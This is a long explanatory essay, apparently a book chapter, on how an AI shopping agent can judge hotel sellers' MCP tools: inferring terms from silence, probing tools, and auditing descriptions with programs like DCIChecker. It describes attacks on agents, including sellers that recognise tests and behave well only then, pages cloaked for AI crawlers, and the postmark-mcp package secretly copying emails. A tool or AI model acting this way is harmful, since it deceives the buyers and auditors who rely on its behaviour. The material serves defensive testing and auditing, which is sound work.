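Sometimes the agent can't find the information it needs on the page, in the terms or anywhere else. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a buyer can still learn a lot from its absence.

Suppose five sellers refund 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the price, respectively, if a buyer cancels. Buyers know these five policies exist but not which seller has which. A seller may publish its rate or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one.

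If nobody publishes, a buyer can only expect the average, 50 per cent. The seller with full refunds is then losing customers who would value its policy, so it publishes. That lowers the average among the rest to 37.5 per cent, which is less than the 75 per cent seller offers, so it publishes too. The process continues:

| Sellers saying nothing | Refund a buyer should expect from them | Who gains by publishing next |
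|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 50% | The 100% seller |
| 0, 25, 50, 75% | 37.5% | The 75% seller |
| 0, 25, 50% | 25% | The 50% seller |
| 0, 25% | 12.5% | The 25% seller |
| 0% | 0% | Nobody |

Even the seller with the second-worst policy, a 25 per cent refund, prefers to disclose it, because buyers would otherwise assume something worse. Only the seller that offers no refund has nothing to gain from disclosure. A buyer who finds no refund policy should therefore assume that there is no refund.

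The argument depends on several conditions. First, buyers must be able to verify the claims. If the worst seller could falsely promise full refunds without consequences, it would, and buyers would learn nothing from the promise. Published terms that the seller has to honour are therefore much better evidence than a sentence in a tool description. Second, publishing must be easy. Adding a line of text takes almost no effort, but the seller needs somewhere to put it, which is one reason UCP's optional field for refund terms is welcome. Leaving that field empty is more suspicious when the seller uses a version of UCP that includes it. Third, the seller must know its own policy. A hotel surely does, but the contractor who wrote its tools may not have asked about it.

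This last condition often fails for tools, if Wang and colleagues are right that developers write descriptions as an afterthought. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence reveals less when some of it is innocent. Take 100 sellers, 20 with each refund rate, and suppose that half of each group say nothing out of neglect. The other half choose. Those offering 50 per cent or more publish, and those offering 0 or 25 per cent keep quiet. The silent group then consists of 50 careless sellers, whose refunds average 50 per cent, and 20 evasive ones, whose refunds average 12.5 per cent:

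(50 × 50% + 20 × 12.5%) / 70 ≈ 39%

If only a tenth of the sellers are careless, the figure falls to about 18 per cent, because the seller at 25 per cent now does better by publishing. An agent should therefore treat silence as a bad sign, and a worse one when fewer sellers are careless.

The agent can reduce this uncertainty by asking. A hotel that never thought to mention refunds can answer a direct question in one sentence. If the hotel receives the question and avoids answering, neglect is a much less likely explanation, and the original argument applies almost fully.

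### People infer too little from silence

The theory also requires buyers to be suspicious, and people often aren't. In an experiment published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin showed one player a secret number from 1 to 5, which the player could reveal or hide but not lie about. The other player guessed the number and earned more for being accurate, while the first earned more when the guess was high. The theory predicts that players will reveal every number except perhaps 1. In practice they revealed high numbers but often hid low ones, and many guessers put the hidden numbers too high. The players who hid numbers were aware of this, and on average they predicted the guesses accurately. The guessers became more sceptical only with repeated feedback about the true numbers.

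Cinema audiences seem to make the same mistake. In a 2012 study, Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo looked at 1,303 widely released films. Distributors had not shown some of them to critics before opening. After accounting for other differences, the researchers found that these films earned 10 to 30 per cent more at the US box office than films critics had seen in advance, and left their audiences disappointed. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that some people don't ask why a film has no reviews.

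A shopper who books one hotel a year gets little of the feedback that helped in the laboratory, but an agent can do better if its builder plans for it. GPT-4o-mini's preference for complete descriptions doesn't show whether a model draws the right conclusion when information is missing, because the model may simply favour detail. A builder can test this by giving the model two offers that are identical except that one states "25 per cent refund on cancellation" and the other doesn't mention refunds. A suspicious buyer prefers the first unless it has reason to think that the second seller isn't hiding worse terms, while a naive buyer may reject the first because it promises only a partial refund.

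Making the inference in ordinary code is simpler than leaving it to the model. When an entry in the agent's comparison table is "not stated", the code can replace it with a cautious value, such as no refund, after the seller has had a chance to answer. This also gives sellers a reason to publish their terms. A hotel with a poor refund policy benefits from hiding it if agents ignore missing terms, but not if they assume the worst.

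### The hotel without a cancellation tool

The user in the earlier example will learn on Tuesday morning whether Friday's trip is going ahead. The first hotel advertises $360 for the stay, and the second charges $405 with free cancellation until Tuesday afternoon.

The checklist shows that the first hotel has no tool for cancelling, requesting refunds, changing a completed booking or reaching a person. The agent can't yet tell whether the hotel is hiding something, since the hotel's software may not support cancellation by agents.

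The agent therefore opens the hotel's website. Suppose it finds a "Manage booking" page with a cancel button, and terms that allow a full refund until seven days before arrival and nothing afterwards. The hotel does allow cancellation, so a tool list without it was incomplete. But this user would need to cancel three days before arrival, when refunds are no longer available. A cancellation tool would not have got the user a refund, and an agent that checked only whether one existed would have overlooked the seven-day deadline.

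Now suppose that the website doesn't mention cancellation and the hotel doesn't answer the agent's question. The second hotel publishes its policy, so it is evidently possible to do so. The agent assumes that the first hotel refunds nothing and compares the expected costs. If p is the chance that the trip falls through, the first hotel costs $360 whatever happens, and the second costs $405 × (1 − p) on average. The second is cheaper when

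p > 45/405 ≈ 11%

Assuming no refund may be too harsh, as the hotel may just be careless. If the agent instead assumes a 39 per cent refund, the second hotel is cheaper when p is above about 17 per cent. How the agent interprets the silence therefore changes the decision only if the user puts the chance of cancelling between 11 and 17 per cent. If the user says it is one in four, the second hotel costs about $304 on average. The first costs $360 without a refund or about $325 with the partial one, both excluding its undisclosed fee of $25 a night.

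## Testing a tool by calling it

The agent still needs the first hotel's fee for its calculation. It has read the hotel's tool descriptions and website, and the hotel hasn't answered its question. The agent can still call the hotel's tools to see how they behave. A probe is a call that an agent makes to learn how a tool behaves, rather than to get its result.

Calling a tool doesn't require the seller's code, and it can expose faults that automated code analysis misses. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), code analysis exposed two of nine deliberately flawed servers, while running them exposed all nine. The code analyzer failed on every server written in JavaScript, so a better one would have narrowed the gap. The researchers also ran the servers in a monitored sandbox, whereas a buyer's agent sees only the replies.

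### Harmless calls first

An agent can test a tool most safely by requesting information any visitor might want, such as a price, an available date or the terms of a rate. The next safest option is a call the agent can undo, such as adding an item to a basket and then removing it.

The seller's labels are a poor guide to which calls are safe. MCP's annotations can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that no annotation states whether the buyer can reverse a call. A tool can also keep its read-only label after its code starts writing records, and the automatic gate that *ToolContractGate* (2026) describes would let it through. An agent should therefore send probes from a session with no saved card, so that a mislabelled tool has no card to charge.

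Some sellers offer a test mode. It is useful for checking that calls have the right format, but it lets the seller see which calls are tests.

### Reading the record before and after

A tool's reply is only the seller's account of what the tool did. An agent can check that account by reading the relevant record before and after the call.

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, applied this idea to simulated services used to test agents. In a simulated phone company, a tool for buying extra data was supposed to work only on active lines. Their program found a suspended line and requested 40 GB, and the tool added the data and created a draft bill for $80. A car-rental tool included the customer's return time in its confirmation but never stored it. In a simulated hospital, which they checked by reading the code, the software reported that each change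 to a patient's record had been "executed successfully" but did not change the record.

An agent that trusted the confirmations would have missed the last two faults. In all, Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed seven defects in 34 tools, but their calls mostly confirmed faults that someone had already found in the code. When they planted defects, the program missed most of them. In 29 of 33 misses, the program had a suitable rule, but none of its calls triggered the fault.

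They could also copy the complete state of each simulation, while a hotel guest can read only what the hotel shows. That is sometimes enough to learn what a tool does. For example, the description of `select_room` left it unclear whether the hotel holds the room. If `search_rooms` reports four double rooms left before the agent calls `select_room` and three afterward, the tool probably holds the room, unless another guest booked one between the two searches.

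### Questions whose answers must agree

An agent rarely knows the right price of a room, but it may know how two prices should relate. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) gives the example of a shop search: if a customer searches all regions and then only one, everything in the second list should also be in the first. Similar relations work for a hotel:

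| Ask for | Then ask for | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| One night | The same night and the next | The longer stay costs at least as much |
| All double rooms | Double rooms with free cancellation | The second list contains nothing new |
| Rooms sorted by price | Rooms sorted by guest rating | Both complete lists contain the same rooms |
| A price in dollars | The same price in euros | The amounts match at a normal exchange rate |

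A broken relation is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove deceit. For example, a hotel may sell two nights for less than one during a promotion, and a room can sell out between two searches.

Tests of this kind often find simpler problems first. *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) reports that many of its tests on two real web services ended early because a service crashed or didn't match its documentation. ToolFuzz is a program that sends varied inputs to tools and compares the results with the tools' documentation. It was run on 32 tools from the LangChain library and 35 custom ones. According to *PALADIN* (2025), ToolFuzz found over twenty times as many such failures as prompting a model to look for them.

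Consistency tests can miss a lot, because a seller can be consistently misleading. The first hotel quotes $120 for one night, $240 for two and $360 for three. These quotes are consistent with each other, but they all leave out the fee.

### Asking from another account

A seller may give different customers different answers to the same query, even if each customer gets a consistent answer. To detect this, somebody has to send the query from several accounts, places or browsers at about the same time.

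Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues (2013), in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, used observations from many volunteers to find suspicious shops, then collected prices from those shops systematically. At several retailers, prices for the same product differed by 10 to 30 per cent depending on where and how the researchers looked, and in isolated cases one price was double another. They could not explain the gaps by currency, shipping or tax. The figures are too old to describe today's shops, but an agent can repeat the method with little effort. A member's discount could innocently explain a difference, so the agent should compare accounts that ought to get the same price.

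### Marked data that shows who passed it on

An agent can't tell from a hotel's replies that the hotel sells its guests' email addresses, but it can find out by giving each seller a different address and waiting to see who writes to it. *CanaryTrap* (2020) describes a system that shared a unique email address with each Facebook app, then monitored the incoming mail and Facebook's tool for showing which advertisers hold a user's details. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes websites using the same method on their visitors. The sites showed each visiting program different invented names and numbers, and the researchers looked for these in chatbots' answers.

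Marked data works only if the seller uses it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) calculates that a thief who picks at random from m real passwords and k planted ones takes a planted one with probability k/(m + k). With four real passwords and one planted, that is 20 per cent, but it can fall to zero if the thief recognises the fake. An email alias avoids the problem, because the hotel has no other address for the guest. The alias also delivers the guest's mail, so nobody has to give false details.

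The answer comes too late for the current booking. Even if the alias receives no spam, the hotel may have shared the guest's name and dates without the address.

### How many clean calls are enough?

Suppose a tool misbehaves at random in a share p of its calls. The chance that n independent calls all look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

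(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n calls without a fault, the agent can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n.

| Clean calls | Upper bound on the fault rate | Chance of missing a fault in 5% of calls | Chance of missing a fault in 1% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% | 55% |
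| 100 | 3% | 0.6% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | Almost zero | 5% |

If a tool fails on one call in twenty, a test of twenty calls will miss the fault more than a third of the time. An agent needs 300 calls without a failure to bound the failure rate at 1 per cent.

The calls also have to be independent and resemble real use. Sending the same search 300 times in a minute is closer to one observation than to 300. The calls should also vary. The MCP software kits for Python and TypeScript passed every required check in two existing test suites, but *MCPGuard* (2026) confirmed 32 faults in the same kits. The suites mostly sent correctly formed requests, and the faults were mostly in how the kits handled bad ones.

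The first hotel's fee applies to every booking, so an agent can find it with one call that gets far enough in the booking process. Calling `select_room` 300 times won't reveal the fee because that step comes too early.

### What probes have caught

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present the most thorough test on agent tools. They record a trusted tool's responses to up to 512 queries. Later, they send a secret random selection of those queries to whatever tool now has the same description and compare the responses. If the responses differ too much, the agent doesn't use the tool.

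This check was tested on ten tools that had been replaced with faulty copies. For eight of them, a strict comparison with 8 questions accepted the copy 15 per cent of the time on average. This fell to 0.6 per cent with 32 questions and to zero with 64. The other two copies passed regardless of the number of questions, because no recorded question tested the part that had changed. In a trial with 16 agent tasks, wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in 9 with it. The agent's success score was perfect in both cases, so the score alone would not have revealed the wrong values.

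Chen and colleagues also sent the same questions to 59 real tools for eleven weeks. The answers from seven tools changed without a change in version number. The researchers found no sign of malice, and three of the seven were weather tools with newer content. Still, a clean test shows only how a tool behaved on the day it was tested.

The method needs a record from when the tool gave accurate information. If a hotel has hidden its fee from the start, its tool's responses would still match the record.

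Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested unofficial resellers of access to well-known AI models. Of 24 offers from three resellers, 11 failed a test that identifies a model by its answers. The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37 per cent on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84 per cent for the version the team bought from Google. Zhang and colleagues note that such a test can provide evidence that a reseller swapped the model, but can't prove it. They didn't warn the resellers, because that might have changed what the resellers delivered.

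### Sellers that recognised a test

Volkswagen is the best-known case. From the 2009 model year, the software in its US diesel cars used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect a laboratory emissions test, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from cars as they drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, though it had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval process.

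Uber used a program called Greyball to avoid officials who were investigating whether it operated illegally. The program identified likely officials from clues such as payment cards linked to police credit unions, then showed them nonexistent cars in the app. Inspectors in Portland, Oregon, tried to order rides in 2014 and couldn't get one, but their attempts did not reveal why. The New York Times reported on Greyball in March 2017, using accounts and documents from current and former employees, and Uber then said it would stop using the program against officials.

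Meta's case is closer to an online shop. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters investigation into Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta learned which words Japanese regulators typed when they looked for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The library then looked free of scams to the regulators, although Meta had not begun to filter them out systematically. The regulators could have varied their search terms, but only if they had known that Meta was watching them.

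Crypto wallets often simulate a transaction and show the user the expected result before asking for approval. Zengo's *Security vulnerability in popular web3 transaction simulation solutions* shows how a contract could detect the simulation. Some simulators used unrealistic values for details of the blockchain, so a contract could be written to behave well whenever it detected one of those values. In Zengo's demonstration, the preview showed the user receiving about $30 for 10 cents, but the real transaction returned nothing. Zengo found the weakness in almost every simulator it inspected, and most of the vendors quickly fixed it by using realistic values.

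Thieves have also exploited the delay between preview and approval. ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes how they let the wallet show a harmless result, then changed the contract before the user's transaction went through. One victim lost 143.45 ETH, about $460,000, according to SC Media. Running the preview again just before approval shortens the delay but can't remove it.

Websites can do the same to AI agents. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a demonstration by the security company SPLX, whose test sites showed one page to ordinary browsers and another to the crawlers of ChatGPT and Perplexity. The sites needed only the name each visiting program gave to tell them apart. A buyer can detect this by comparing the page its agent received with the same page in an ordinary browser. SPLX built the sites itself, so the demonstration doesn't show how common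 the practice is, but marketers are discussing it, and King (2026) argues in *Quick Tip* for serving language models different content from what people see.

A seller doesn't need to recognise a test if it can wait for testing to end. In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) recount how the postmark-mcp package behaved properly through fifteen versions before an update began sending the messages it handled to an outsider. They built a monitor that learns a server's normal behaviour and looks for later changes. In their simulations, it lowered the success rate of such attacks from 69.5 to 42.7 per cent.

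In each of these cases, the deception was exposed by a measurement in normal use, an insider, a journalist or a researcher looking for differences between test results and real behavior, rather than by repeating the official test.

### Why the 3/n bound fails

Let q be the share of probes that the seller takes for real calls. If the seller behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a probe, a fault that affects a share p of real calls appears in only a share q × p of probes. After n clean probes, the bound becomes

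p < 3/(q × n)

Here q is the share of probes that the seller fails to recognise as tests. If q = 1, 300 clean probes indicate that the fault rate is below 1 per cent. If the seller recognises nine probes in ten, q is 0.1 and the same 300 clean probes indicate only that the rate is below 10 per cent. If it recognises them all, q is zero and the probes give no information about real calls. The agent doesn't know q, so it can't correct the estimate afterwards.

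*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar point about regulators who test a company's decisions for discrimination. If the company controls the only interface and gives acceptable answers there, sending more queries doesn't help, but checking the answers against a second source outside the company's control does. In an experiment with census data, 127 such comparisons gave a 70 per cent chance of detecting manipulation, even though the two sources didn't match perfectly.

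The tester also has to keep the reference data private. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company which knows the data can always choose answers that make it look both fair and honest. Chen and colleagues found the same with tools. A copy that answered correctly only on a fixed, known set of questions passed every time it was tested on that set, but usually failed when the questions were chosen secretly.

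### Making probes look like purchases

A tester can disguise its calls as real traffic by reusing requests that customers have made, with personal details removed and dates changed. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes this approach, using test prompts designed to look like ordinary use. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes how a server can tell language models apart by the prose each writes into a tool's inputs, so the tester should also use the same model and software as real buyers. Even then, a customer who makes 300 searches and never buys looks odd. The disguise also stops working at payment, which is when the first hotel reveals its fee.

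Godinot and colleagues hide the test differently, by making the company answer a much larger set of questions without learning which ones count. A company that cheats then has to falsify far more answers to pass. A regulator could require a hotel chain to do this, but a shopper couldn't.

An undercover purchase includes payment and can continue to cancellation and refund, the stage where the fraudulent crypto tokens trapped their buyers. Because the purchase is real, the seller can't recognise it by what the buyer does, but it can still recognise the buyer, as Uber did, so the account and card must be ordinary ones. The main drawback is the price, since 300 one-night test stays at $145 each would cost $43,500. A few purchases are enough to find frequent faults, though. If half of all bookings are overcharged, five purchases will all miss the fault only about 3 per cent of the time.

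The third reply is to pool the records of many agents. Whenever an agent books a room, it reports the prices the hotel quoted and charged. These calls are all real, so q is 1, and 300 bookings without an overcharge put an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the overcharging rate. This requires no extra calls. The pool also provides the second source that a single tester lacks.

Pooling looks like the best of the three for a seller with many customers, but it has weaknesses. Somebody has to be overcharged before anyone else gets a warning. A seller could submit invented records, so the pool needs proof that each purchase took place. An average can also hide overcharging aimed at a small group. If a hotel overcharges only guests from one country, and three of the 300 records come from there, the pool gives very little evidence of how it treats them. Small hotels and new sellers may have no records,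 so a few undercover purchases are the better choice for them.

### What probing costs other people

Every probe uses someone else's computer. A full check by Chen and colleagues takes up to 512 calls, and several minutes if the tool is slow. If a thousand agents each sent 300 probes to the same small hotel, it would receive 300,000 calls from agents whose users may never book. Many sites limit how fast a visitor can send requests, and an agent that exceeds the limit can get its user blocked. It is better for one tester to probe the tool and share the results with the date of the test.

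False holds do more direct harm. If `select_room` holds a room for fifteen minutes, twenty probes can make a small hotel look full and send real guests elsewhere. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues threats to software, lists this as an attack called denial of inventory. An agent that finds it has placed a hold should release it and stop probing that tool.

Terms of service are harder to reconcile with secret testing, because many sites restrict automated access or require accurate details. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging among other things that Perplexity's shopping agent passed itself off as an ordinary Chrome browser. An agent can avoid most of this conflict by identifying itself as an agent on every call without revealing which calls are tests. The seller then can't single out the tests. It could still treat all agents worse than people, but the user can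 check for that by opening the ordinary page. A buyer's agent doesn't need to go further and invent guests or card numbers.

### Finding the hotel's fee before paying

The agent begins with the least risky calls. It already knows that the quotes for one, two and three nights are consistent, and a search without the user's login returns the same prices, but neither check reveals the fee.

Next, it looks in a pool of other agents' records. Suppose the pool holds a single recent booking at this hotel, for one night, with a quote of $120 and a charge of $145. The hotel evidently adds $25, but one record can't show whether it does so per night or per stay. The difference decides which hotel is cheaper:

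| If the $25 fee is | Three nights at the first hotel | Three nights at the second hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Per stay | $385 | $405 |
| Per night | $435 | $405 |

A record of a longer stay would settle the question, but there is none. The only test left is to call `book_room` itself with the user's real name and dates, leaving the card field empty. Before making the call, the agent checks that the schema requires a card and that the session has no saved card. It also asks the user, because if the hotel accepted the booking without a card, the user would have a reservation and no tool for cancelling it.

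Suppose the hotel replies, "Card details missing. Amount due: $435." The agent now knows the fee is $25 a night and has paid nothing. If the reply had mentioned only the missing card, the agent would have had to treat the total as unknown and could have suggested a phone call.

The reply doesn't bind the hotel, so an agent would still need to check the final price before booking there. This user has no reason to book there, because the second hotel, at $435, is cheaper even if the trip is certain to go ahead.

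## Outside checks on what tools declare

The agent learned the first hotel's full price only because an error message happened to include it. An agent can't make a hotel disclose its code, prove who runs its tools or correct a description. Other parties have more access or authority. Researchers can compare the descriptions of thousands of tools with the tools' code, and a directory can refuse to list a seller whose descriptions are wrong.

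### Reading the code behind a description

Shi and colleagues built a program, DCIChecker, that looks for description-code inconsistency without running the tools. It handles each tool in five steps:

1. Find where the server's code registers the tool, and copy the name, text and input schema that an agent would see.
2. Collect the code the tool can reach, starting with its own function and following calls to other parts of the project, three levels deep. List sensitive operations separately, such as sending data over the network.
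3. Give the description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ask whether they are consistent.
4. Ask the same model, separately, whether they are inconsistent.
5. If both answers name the same fault, or neither finds one, accept the result. Otherwise, have the model read both explanations and decide.

Collecting the reachable code is necessary because a tool's own function may be only a few lines long. If `book_room` passed the guest's details to another function that charged the card, a check of `book_room` alone would miss the charge.

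Language models tend to go along with the way a question is phrased, so it is useful to ask both questions, even though a yes to one should mean a no to the other. Shi and colleagues measured this effect on 400 tools that they had also checked by hand, of which 197 had a real mismatch and 203 were sound.

| Question put to the model | Mismatches found, of 197 | Sound tools wrongly flagged, of 203 |
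|---|---|---|
| Are they consistent? | 93 | 4 |
| Are they inconsistent? | 197 | 53 |
| Both, with arbitration | 192 | 8 |

The model missed more than half of the mismatches when asked to confirm that nothing was wrong. When asked to find a fault, it caught every mismatch but also wrongly flagged a quarter of the sound tools. The two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, so many of the final results depended on the arbitration step.

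Wrong accusations would be a bigger problem in real use than in this sample, because most tools are sound. The full study covered 17,030 tools with usable descriptions. At the sample's error rate, asking only the fault-finding question would wrongly flag more than 3,000 of them, more than the number with real mismatches.

With both questions and arbitration, DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools (11.2 per cent). Another 2,170 tools had no description at all. Of the 2,214 servers in the study, all written in Python, 775 (35 per cent) had at least one flagged tool, and just 183 servers accounted for 60 per cent of the cases. An auditor who finds one mismatch in a seller's tools therefore has good reason to check the others more closely.

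### How many mismatches the check missed

In the sample of 400, DCIChecker's recall, meaning the share of real mismatches that it found, was 97 per cent. That is too high for the full set because of the way Shi and colleagues chose the sample. They took 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had cleared. Of the flagged tools, 8 turned out to be sound, and of the cleared tools, 5 turned out to be inconsistent. In the full set, however, cleared tools outnumber flagged ones by about eight to one, so a small miss rate adds up to many missed tools:

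- Correctly flagged: 1,907 × 192/200 ≈ 1,831
- Missed: 15,123 × 5/200 ≈ 378
- All mismatches: 1,831 + 378 = 2,209

Recall is then 1,831/2,209, or about 83 per cent. The true share of inconsistent tools is 2,209/17,030, or about 13 per cent.

With only five misses to go on, the miss rate among cleared tools could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 per cent, which would put recall between about 67 and 92 per cent. A flag from DCIChecker is strong evidence of a mismatch, because 96 per cent of the flags in the sample were right. A clean result lowers the chance of a mismatch from about 13 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

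### A similar figure from a different measurement

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports a figure of about 13 per cent, from running an earlier program, MCPDiff, on 10,240 servers. MCPDiff also follows the calls within the code, but compares the result with the project's README and similar files, which people read before installing a server. A language model lists the features it finds in the code and in these files. MCPDiff then turns each feature into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how much of what the code does is covered in the documentation.

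| Share of features that match | Servers |
|---|---|
| All | 5,303 |
| 80 to 100% | 3,544 |
| 40 to 80% | 1,079 |
| Under 40% | 314 |

The bottom two rows make up the 13 per cent. That figure is a share of servers, whereas the corrected figure for DCIChecker is a share of tools, so their agreement is a coincidence.

MCPDiff also ignores claims that the code does not fulfil, because its designers were looking for hidden functions. Such claims can still harm a buyer. If a hotel's tool advertises free cancellation but has no code to provide it, the guest may lose the price of the room. This kind of overclaiming made up 35 per cent of the mismatches that Shi and colleagues found.

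The hidden functions can also cost users money. The documentation of longport-mcp, a server that connects agents to a brokerage, left out the functions for submitting and cancelling orders. Someone who installed the server to look up share prices could have unknowingly given an agent the power to trade.

Shi and colleagues compared the two programs, using their own reconstruction of MCPDiff because they could not find a version to run. The reconstruction caught 90 of the 197 real mismatches, and DCIChecker caught 192. This test heavily favored DCIChecker, because 192 of the 197 examples came from its own flags. In a second test, on 280 mismatches they had created by altering sound tools, DCIChecker caught 263 and MCPDiff caught 112, so DCIChecker seems clearly better. DCIChecker did worst on vague descriptions, where it caught 26 of 40.

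Neither study provides much evidence about shops. The MCPDiff sample contained 72 e-commerce servers, of which 26 fully matched their documentation and 11 fell below 80 per cent.

### Scanners that look for attacks

Several companies offer security scanners for MCP servers that a registry could use instead, but these look for attacks rather than inaccurate declarations, and they don't detect attacks reliably. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports a test in which the scanner mcp-scan detected 4 of 120 deliberately malicious servers.

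Scanners can also raise far too many alarms. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners rated 96.89 per cent of servers as risky, and that fewer than half of the alerts checked by hand were correct. A warning that applies to nearly every server gives a buyer almost no information. Suppose one server in ten is dangerous and the scanners flag all of those. A flagged server then has a 10.3 per cent chance of being dangerous (0.10/0.9689), compared with 10 per cent before the scan.

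### Code that outsiders can't see

DCIChecker and MCPDiff both need the code, and a hotel that runs its tools on its own machines doesn't have to show that code to anyone. This arrangement is becoming more common. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) found that the share of servers in the official MCP registry available only remotely rose from 42.6 per cent in mid-July to 49.7 per cent in late August.

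A hotel could voluntarily publish its code but then run a different program. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the program they have loaded, and an auditor could compare that statement with the published code. Such statements make it much harder for the hotel to substitute another program.

Even this would do little about the first hotel's fee. Like the `bookSlot` demonstration, `book_room` probably just passes the request to the company's booking system. The $25 is an entry in that system's database, so an auditor who read every line of the tool's code wouldn't find it, and the hotel can change it without editing the code.

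### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

If outsiders can't check whether a tool's description is true, they can still check whether it has changed and who published it. A hash is a short string computed from a text or file. Changing a single character changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly write a different text with the same one. An agent can save the hash of a tool's description when its user first approves the tool, then compare it with the hash of the current description on every later visit.

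A registry can do the same for all its listings. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the official registry for 89 days. About 3.3 per cent of the descriptions changed within 30 days. These were the registry's own summaries, of at most 100 characters, so the figure doesn't cover changes to the longer descriptions that agents read.

Rechecking only the servers that have changed before would miss most later changes. Bharti found that these servers were nearly five times as likely as others to change, but they made up only 5 per cent of the total. Rechecking the top 5 per cent caught about a fifth of the later changes among known servers and a tenth of all later changes, because about half came from new servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry. About 39 descriptions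 changed each day, which is a manageable number to recheck.

The alert shows only that the text has changed. A corrected spelling mistake triggers it, but a new hotel fee doesn't if it appears only in a tool's replies. The agent should therefore show users what changed, or they will soon approve every alert without reading it.

A publisher creates a digital signature by combining the hash with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text. A trusted party still has to confirm that the key belongs to the hotel, much as certificate authorities link keys to web addresses today. The signature does not prove that the description is true or complete, or that the code matches it. A hotel can sign "Complete the reservation" and still add $75 to the bill, though the signature makes it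 harder for the hotel to deny later what it published.

MCP requires none of this. Shen and colleagues point out that an agent can identify a server only by its address or its location on the user's machine, and they recommend signed tool lists. For a large seller, the address already helps a good deal. If the agent finds the tools through the hotel's own website, over an encrypted connection, it can verify that they come from whoever controls that web address.

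A public log protects against a seller that shows different descriptions to different people. Browsers already rely on such logs for website certificates. In September 2015, they helped Google discover that a Symantec subsidiary had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission.

The log arranges the hashes of its entries in a tree. Each hash above the bottom row is computed from the two below it, so the single hash at the top depends on every entry. Proving that an entry is in a log of n entries takes about log₂ n further hashes, or 20 for a million entries. Anyone who has saved an old top hash can detect whether the log's operator later changed the entries it covers.

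If agents accepted only descriptions that appeared in a log, a hotel could not give auditors one version and buyers another without leaving a trace. But a logged description could still be incomplete.

### The email tool that was not Postmark's

The postmark-mcp incident of September 2025 shows when each of these checks works. Postmark sends email for businesses. Someone copied its open-source code for connecting agents to the service and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Fifteen versions worked as described. Koi, the security company that found the fraud, reports that the only change in version 1.0.16 was one added line of code. That line sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled.

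ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says the package first appeared on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September. If these dates are right, all fifteen clean versions came out within two days, so the number of clean versions is a poor way to judge a tool's record. The case also does not seem to fit Koi's account of it as a lesson about trust that a developer builds up over months.

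Koi assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, and from that guessed that about 300 organisations were leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox puts total downloads at 1,643. Nobody knows how many of those copies ever sent an email, so Koi's estimate is very uncertain. Removing the package from npm did not protect people who had already installed it.

| Check | The stolen emails | The invented hotel's fee |
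|---|---|---|
| Hash of the tool description | No alert if only the code changed | No alert |
| Hash of the code | Alert at version 1.0.16, as at every earlier update | Unavailable for a remote tool |
| Publisher's signature | Valid, since the thief can sign | Valid |
| Proof that the named company is the provider | Fails from the first version | Passes |
| Public log | Shows when the code changed | Shows a description with no fee in it |

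Proof of the provider is the only check in the table that would have stopped the theft before it began. Postmark says it had never published its server on npm, so the package would have failed a check that it came from Postmark. Checking only that the publisher was a real person would not have been enough, because, according to Koi, the developer used a real name and had a history of legitimate projects.

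None of the checks reveals the hotel's fee, because they protect buyers from people who impersonate the seller, and the hotel is the actual seller.

### When two providers offer the same tool

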